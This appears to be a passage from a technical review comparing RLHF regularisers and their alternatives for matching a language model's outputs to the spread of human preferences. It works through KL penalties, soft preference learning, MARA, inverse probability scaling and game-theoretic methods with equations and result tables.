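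Scores are also hard to compare across values of β. An appendix defines the reward model's split with the rewards divided by β, so at β = 0.1 a 70/30 preference becomes a target of 99.98/0.02. A policy that put all its probability on the less popular response would score 1.20 against the 70/30 target and 8.5 against the 99.98/0.02 target. Yet standard RLHF on OPT-1.3B scored between 1.16 and 1.20 at all three values of β. Such similar scores would be surprising if the targets differed so much, so the researchers may have used the same rewards throughout.

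### Longer and more predictable answers

The new regulariser changed the answers in ways that could affect the score. The table shows the results with β at 1. Its last column multiplies the average length by the reported entropy, assuming the entropy is an average per token.

| Model and method | Tokens per answer | Perplexity | Entropy per token | Entropy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 113 |
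| Llama-2-7B, α = 0.3 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 201 |
| Llama-2-7B, α = 0.1 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 | 143 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 | 164 |
| OPT-1.3B, α = 0.5 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 | 378 |
| OPT-1.3B, α = 0.1 | 256 | 20.82 | 0.60 | 154 |

Answers more than doubled in length. With α at 0.1, the average was 256 or 257 tokens for both models at every value of β, which suggests that nearly all the answers reached a length limit.

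The regulariser itself could make answers longer. Under the KL penalty, an extra token never improves the objective on average, except through the reward. Under the per-token rule, each extra token that passes the filter adds an entropy bonus. With α at 0.3, Llama-2-7B's answers grew by 146 tokens. Even a net bonus of 0.1 nats per token would add 14.6 to the objective, more than three times the reward gap for a 99% preference. The reward model's bias towards long answers may also have contributed. Standard RLHF with β at 1 kept both models very close to the reference model, which limited the effect of that bias.

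The change in length makes the PM divergence harder to trust. Differences in length are one reason two responses can have extremely unequal probabilities. If almost every answer stops at the same limit, those differences disappear, and the policy's splits may become less extreme without any change in how it treats opinions. The definition of the score also doesn't specify which model generates the two responses. If each policy wrote its own, the methods were scored on different pairs. Scoring every policy on the same pairs, with both responses equally long, would rule out these explanations.

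Another odd result is that the entropy bonus made the next token more predictable. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the filter concentrates the policy on responses above the threshold. Another explanation, based on the per-answer figures, is that the objective rewards entropy over the whole response, so a policy can increase it by writing longer answers even if each token is more predictable. Total entropy rose in three of the four conditional rows and fell slightly in the other, OPT-1.3B with α at 0.1.

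Penn DBEI says the method preserves the diversity of people's feedback. Neither entropy figure can confirm this, because both measure variety in wording, and long answers can use many different words while all expressing the same opinion.

Perplexity rose as α fell. With β at 1 and α at 0.1, it was more than twice as high as under standard RLHF for Llama-2-7B and three times as high for OPT-1.3B. Xiao and colleagues recommend an α between 0.3 and 0.5 as a compromise between preference matching and fluency. They concede that using the reference model to judge whether text is natural seems somewhat arbitrary.

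### The reward model as the target

The PM divergence compares a policy with a trained reward model, and no one judged the final answers in these experiments. If the reward model exaggerates a majority's preference, a policy that copies the exaggeration gets a better score than one that reflects what people want. The improvement of up to 41% is therefore in how well the policy agrees with the reward model, although the abstract describes it as better alignment with human preferences.

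The test prompts also go beyond the questions the theory covers. Xiao and colleagues require matching only when a question has no single correct answer, but the sample prompts in their appendix include questions about which film won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 1955 and why birds fly south for the winter. On such questions, a policy that matched the reward model's uncertainty would score well by sometimes giving wrong answers.

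Multiple-choice questions about opinions would be a cleaner test. Each answer is a single letter, so length has no effect, and with four options the pure regulariser needs no filter to exclude gibberish. Survey data also include the share of people who chose each option, so researchers could fit the rewards to those shares and compare the trained policy's answers directly with the public's.

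## Other ways to loosen the reference model's hold

Soft preference learning, proposed by Slocum and colleagues, reduces the reference model's weight on all text, whereas conditional matching removes it from some text and leaves it at full strength on the rest. The KL penalty combines a bonus for variety with a bonus for text to which the reference model assigns high probability, and soft preference learning weights the two bonuses separately.

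### Separate weights for variety and the reference model

If h is the entropy weight and c is the reference weight, the objective is

E[r(y)] − h · E[ln π(y)] + c · E[ln π_ref(y)]

Taking out the factor −h turns this into

−h · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(c/h) · e^(r(y)/h)))

This has the same form as the KL-penalised objective, so the same argument gives the optimum:

π_tuned(y) = π_ref(y)^(c/h) · e^(r(y)/h) / Z

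The usual KL penalty sets both weights to β, so the exponent on the reference model is 1 whatever the value of β. Exact preference matching needs h = 1 and c = 0. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives the same family of policies by adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty.

With a perfect reward model, the rule for two responses becomes

L(tuned share) = (c · L(p_ref) + L(p*)) / h

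Dividing by h can't change the sign, so c alone determines which response is more likely, and h determines by how much. Under a KL penalty, β controls both. The table covers two responses. People prefer the first by 70%, and the reference model gives it 80%. People prefer the second by 60%, but the reference model gives it only 1%.

| h | c | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 1.5% |
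| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.995% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 88% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 73% | 49% |
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 60% |

Slocum and colleagues state the two-response result in terms of p, the share of people who prefer a response. The response's tuned probability is proportional to π_ref^(c/h) · p^(1/h). They report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80/20 split in preferences becomes 99.9999/0.0001 in the tuned model, even with an unbiased reference model. Reward scale doesn't explain this for DPO, because DPO's loss already fits the implicit rewards to the log-odds.

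They say that h = 1 restores proportional representation, except that the reference model still acts as a prior. The fourth row shows this prior's effect when c is 0.1. The first response's probability is within three points of the share of people who prefer it, but the second response is still slightly less likely than its rival, although 60% of people prefer it. Raising h keeps the responses in the same order as under the KL-trained policy. That policy may already put the majority's favourite second, so Slocum and colleagues are wrong to say that raising h always leaves it on top. Only lowering c can correct the order.

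In their experiments, they kept c at 0.1 and varied h. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and compared it with a DPO model whose variety they raised in the usual way, by increasing the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities. They plotted three measures of quality against three of variety. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than the DPO model in all nine combinations, and it beat every sampling method they tried, including ones designed for high temperatures, in six of them.

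A second experiment used grade-school mathematics problems. On hard problems with 128 attempts each, the new method beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because one attempt at the most likely method usually succeeds. Variety therefore reduced accuracy when the model had only one try. On multiple-choice tests of fact, higher values of h also made the model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

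These tests don't compare a model's answers with the share of people who prefer each one. Slocum and colleagues also found that the method worked best with h between c and 1, so the best-performing models were not the ones closest to matching.

Quality fell at high values of h, but surprisingly, the output never became mostly nonsense. Suppose a vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the reference model gives 90% to the one sensible next token. With h at 1 and c at 0.1, the exponent on the reference model is 0.1. The other tokens together would then outweigh the sensible one by about 9,000 to 1, unless the reward offset this. Slocum and colleagues probably avoided this outcome because they trained with a version of the DPO loss, which compares only the responses in the dataset. Training on readable text does little to push a model towards gibberish, even if the theoretical optimum is mostly gibberish.

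### Raising the reward of rare answers

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* keeps the objective and changes the reward. It argues that narrow output is often the optimal solution to the objective developers set, so better optimisation or more exploration won't fix it. One common cause is a small β. With β at 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response about 10^43 times as likely as another to which the reference model assigns the same probability. The other common cause is equal rewards. When two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, under both the usual reverse KL and the forward KL.

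The researchers checked the formula on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. Two groups of outputs had high rewards, 0.75 for the first and 1 for the second. The reference model made an output in the first group about 6.7 times as likely as one in the second. According to the formula, the trained policy should switch from the first group to the second as β falls below 0.132. In training, the policy favoured the first group at a β of 0.15 and the second at 0.10. The policy started from a uniform distribution, so the lean towards the first group must have come through the penalty. A decisive experiment on opinions would also need to separate the penalty's effect from that of the starting point, although a table of 100 probabilities is far simpler than a language model.

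Their remedy is mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled responses, the training program does the following:

1. It accepts every response whose reward reaches a threshold.
2. Among these, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. It replaces the reward of each accepted response y with r(z) + β · (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)).
4. It leaves the other rewards alone and trains as usual.

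In the geometry problem, the reference model uses classical constructions 95% of the time and coordinates 5%, and either method earns a reward of 1. Constructions are the anchor, so with β at 0.1, the reward for coordinates rises by 0.1 × ln 19, or about 0.29. This increase exactly cancels the 19-to-1 ratio, so the optimal policy uses both methods equally often.

Giving accepted responses equal probability does not match preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee, the reference model suggests it 80% of the time, and β is 1. Accepting both drinks gives a 50/50 policy. Accepting only coffee changes nothing, because coffee is its own anchor, and the policy suggests coffee 90% of the time, as in standard RLHF, so no threshold gives 70%. A variant could match preferences among accepted responses by adding β · r(y) to the rarity bonus in place of the fixed r(z). This would work much like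 conditional matching, but would filter responses by reward instead of by the reference model's probability.

MARA also treats each accepted string equally, so an opinion that can be phrased in more ways gets more probability. This doesn't matter if an answer is a single number, but for essays the exact optimum would heavily favour long answers.

In the simplest language test, Qwen2.5-3B had to give a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and any valid answer was rewarded. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. Many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. The formula predicts that the ordinary penalty preserves the original model's ratio between the two answers. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the drift that d'Aliberti and colleagues describe probably contributed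 to the collapse in the ordinary runs.

The second test used creative requests, whose answers no program can check. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and set the threshold at a high percentile of each batch's rewards. They built MARA on RLOO, a relative of GRPO, so RLOO is the fairest comparison.

| Method | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
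|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain with the usual KL penalty could be due to chance. The gain with the forward KL is more convincing, but the test has no forward-KL run without MARA for comparison. Neither version restored the original model's diversity of meaning, though there was no sign that quality fell.

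In chemistry, the researchers added MARA to REINVENT, a standard method that trains a language model to write molecules. With MARA, REINVENT found between 4% and 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules, depending on the task and the required score. The measured structural diversity of the molecules hardly changed.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the average reward itself, before any penalty. An average weights each outcome by its current probability. They show that under idealised training the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

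p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

where p is an outcome's probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one therefore pulls ahead. This is the drift that d'Aliberti and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, with correct solution A at 30%, correct solution B at 20% and wrong answers at 50%, the equation implies that A's share of the correct answers rises from 60% to about 83% by the time wrong answers fall to 1%.

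Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty can only oppose it. Their theorem covers an objective without a penalty, but the optimum with a penalty keeps the reference model's ratio between equally good answers. In the PantryPlan experiment, a β of 0.3 preserved nearly all the variety. The equation also predicts no drift if every outcome earns the same reward, because a is then zero for all of them.

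Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the example, a correct A earns 1/0.3, or 3.33, and a correct B earns 1/0.2, or 5. A still appears more often but earns less each time, so both outcomes receive the same total reward on average. Training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

That target is proportional to r, while preference matching needs a target proportional to e^r. With rewards of 0.85 for coffee and 0 for tea, the policy would always suggest coffee. Adding 1 to both rewards leaves the preferences unchanged, but the policy would then suggest coffee 65% of the time. A developer could fix this by using e^r as the reward, which is 2.34 for coffee and 1 for tea. The policy would then suggest coffee 70% of the time, and adding a constant to both original rewards would make no difference.

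Sinha and colleagues keep the KL penalty but say that in their method it only interpolates between the reward-proportional distribution and the reference model. For example, suppose the rewards are 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea, and the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time. With β at 1, training ends at 75% coffee, between people's 70% and the reference model's 80%, whereas standard RLHF goes past both, to 90%. With β at 0.1, their method gives 71%, so weakening the penalty removes most of the reference model's bias. If the reference model already suggests coffee 70% of the time, training leaves the policy there rather than counting the same preference twice.

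The method also counts outcomes instead of strings. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by seven. Ordinary GRPO ended up at the first almost every time, while the corrected version visited both about equally often. Routes to a destination are like phrasings of an opinion, so this is one way to count meanings if a program can recognise when two answers mean the same thing.

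Their main language-model test was HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid answers. The score is the share of valid answers that appear in a model's samples. All the methods kept a KL penalty towards the original model. FlowRL, the third method in the table, trains a policy towards a distribution set by the rewards.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
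| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Logical rules for genetics | 10% | 11% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's on creative requests, but the tasks are very different. The chemistry results show that such comparisons across papers mean little. Both teams used REINVENT as the baseline on a task called ALL-AMIDE, with the same required score. REINVENT found 5,433 molecules in the MARA experiments. Sinha and colleagues allowed it 5,000 evaluations, and it found one molecule, while their own method found 1,478.

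In practice, the training program has to estimate each outcome's probability from a small group of samples. An answer with a 1% share appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 and gets no credit in the rest. The program also caps the scaling to keep training stable, and the cap weakens the correction most for rare answers. When Sinha and colleagues varied the group size and the cap, results on the causal puzzles ranged from 18% to 44%, with no steady trend. They add that the method doesn't directly apply to algorithms that learn a separate estimate of future reward, such as the usual form of PPO. For open-ended opinions, someone would also have to sort the answers into outcomes during training.

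### A divergence that punishes omissions

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues (2026) try to preserve variety by replacing the usual KL with other f-divergences. Their method draws samples from the initial policy and penalises the new policy for becoming less likely to produce them.

This protects coverage because the forward KL averages over what the reference model writes, so the penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of a common reference answer approaches zero. With an 80/20 reference model, a policy that cuts tea to 1% has a usual KL divergence of 0.18 and a forward one of 0.43. Cutting tea further, to 0.01%, raises the usual divergence only to 0.22 but triples the forward one to 1.34.

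A weak penalty does much less damage under the forward KL. If the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often, 70% of people prefer coffee and β is 0.1, the optimal policy suggests tea 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.02% under the usual KL. That is still far below the 30% of people who prefer tea. The improvement also depends on the reference model suggesting tea often enough. If it suggests tea 1% of the time, the optimal policy under the forward KL does so only 0.1% of the time.

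This approach preserves coverage of the reference model's own answers, so it protects what that model already did well but can't make up for answers it rarely gave. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, as they do with the usual KL. The method suits the problem Li and colleagues study, in which a model loses correct solutions it could once produce. On mathematics and database queries, it improved both the success rate of a single attempt and the chance of at least one success in several attempts. It also reduced forgetting on other tasks. *The Choice of Divergence* acknowledges that the method depends on the base model's abilities, which are limited on harder problems. None of these results measure whether a model's answers match people's preferences.

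### Dropping, averaging or updating the reference model

Some relatives of DPO, such as SimPO and ORPO, have no reference model in their loss. They differ in detail, but the simplest loss of this kind is that of Slocum and colleagues with h = 1 and c = 0:

−ln σ(ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l))

Suppose training starts from a model that suggests coffee 80% of the time and 70% of labellers prefer coffee. Under this loss, the model begins by predicting that coffee wins 80% of comparisons. Out of 100 comparisons, each of the 70 that coffee wins gets a weight of 0.2, for a total of 14, and each of the 30 that tea wins gets 0.8, for a total of 24. Training therefore shifts the policy towards tea until it suggests coffee 70% of the time. Ordinary DPO instead raises coffee's share to 90%, because it measures preferences relative to the starting model.

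The starting model can still influence the result. The loss fixes only the ratios between responses that labellers compared, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If they compared coffee with tea but never with water, the loss won't correct a starting model that suggests water too rarely. The starting model also usually writes the responses that labellers see, so an opinion it never expresses is never compared. If training stops early, some of the starting model's bias remains. Nothing in the loss keeps the model fluent, or stops opinions with many phrasings from getting too much of the total probability, the problem that Xu and colleagues identified.

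Averaging several reference models helps only if their biases differ. Penalising the average divergence from two models is equivalent to using one reference model whose log-odds are the average of theirs. If one suggests coffee 80% of the time and the other 30%, the combined reference suggests it 57% of the time. With β at 1, the tuned policy then suggests coffee 75% of the time, compared with 90% using the first model alone or 50% using the second. But if both models were trained on similar text and suggest coffee 80% of the time, averaging them changes nothing.

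Another option is to update the reference model during training, as in Learn Your Reference Model. This lets the policy move further from the original model, but n complete rounds with the same rewards and β have the same optimum as one round with β divided by n, so the original model's bias remains in full. If the reference model keeps following the policy, the policy's split between two responses can settle between 0% and 100% only if people are exactly evenly divided, and then the original ratio doesn't change. For every other pair, the majority's response eventually approaches 100%. A developer could stop training before that happens, but then the stopping point determines the split.

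### Games between policies

Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward model and trains two policies against each other. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the share of people who prefer that response. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy could do better by changing on its own. This equilibrium is the maximal lottery again, so when people split 51/49 between two responses, the policy always gives the majority's response.

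A different payoff might avoid that. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider payoffs that apply some function to the share of people who prefer one response to the other. They show that a wide range of functions leads the policy to choose a response that beats every other, whenever one exists. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, such a response always exists, barring ties, because the response with the highest reward wins every comparison. With these functions, the policy therefore mixes responses only when preferences form a cycle.

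They then prove that no smooth function of this kind always makes the matching policy the only equilibrium. For the equilibrium to be unique and include every response, the matching policy must earn the same payoff whichever response the opponent gives, for every possible set of preferences. Moving a little probability between two responses while keeping the payoffs equal rules out almost every formula, leaving only a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between the two matching probabilities, and the inverse of that ratio. The logarithm fails because it makes the payoff depend on the opponent's response, and a constant fails because it makes every policy an equilibrium.

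The inverse ratio works only if the payoff for two identical responses depends on the number of possible responses, n. That payoff is n − 1, and the payoff for two different responses is minus the matching probability of the opponent's response divided by that of one's own. With coffee at 70% and tea at 30%, the equilibrium is 70/30. Adding water as a third option would raise the payoff for identical responses from 1 to 2, and for ten-token answers from a 32,000-token vocabulary it would be about 10^45. Shi and colleagues reasonably rule this out because nobody could train with it.

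The theorem concerns games without a regulariser. Suppose the payoff is the log-odds of the population share. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, this is r(y) − r(y′), where y′ is the opponent's response, so the opponent doesn't affect which policy is best. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy is exactly the matching policy. But this is the same as the pure objective of Xiao and colleagues, including its problem with gibberish, so the game adds nothing. A game would add something for populations with cyclic preferences, which no reward can represent, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to define a matching policy for them.

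### The remedies compared

The table assumes an accurate reward model and training that reaches the optimum, except where it mentions test results.

| Remedy | Reference model's influence | Exact matching | Cost in fluency or correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | Full, at every β | Only with β = 1 and a uniform reference model | Preserves fluency; a strong penalty limits correctness |
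| Separate weights | Exponent of c/h | With h = 1 and c = 0 | Quality falls as h rises; fewer correct first attempts |
| MARA | None among accepted answers, full among others | No, accepted answers become equally likely | No clear loss in tests; long text untested at the optimum |
| Inverse probability scaling | Shrinks to nothing as β falls | With e^r as the reward and no penalty | Needs recognisable outcomes; unstable for rare ones |
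| Forward KL and similar divergences | Full between equally rewarded answers | No | Better correctness in tests, within the base model's abilities |
| No reference model in the loss | Only through the starting model and its data | On compared pairs, with h = 1 | Nothing in the loss protects fluency |
| Updated reference model | Original lean remains, but rewards count for more | No | Weaker protection with each update |
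| Game without a regulariser | None | No, the majority's response wins | Nothing in the objective protects fluency |
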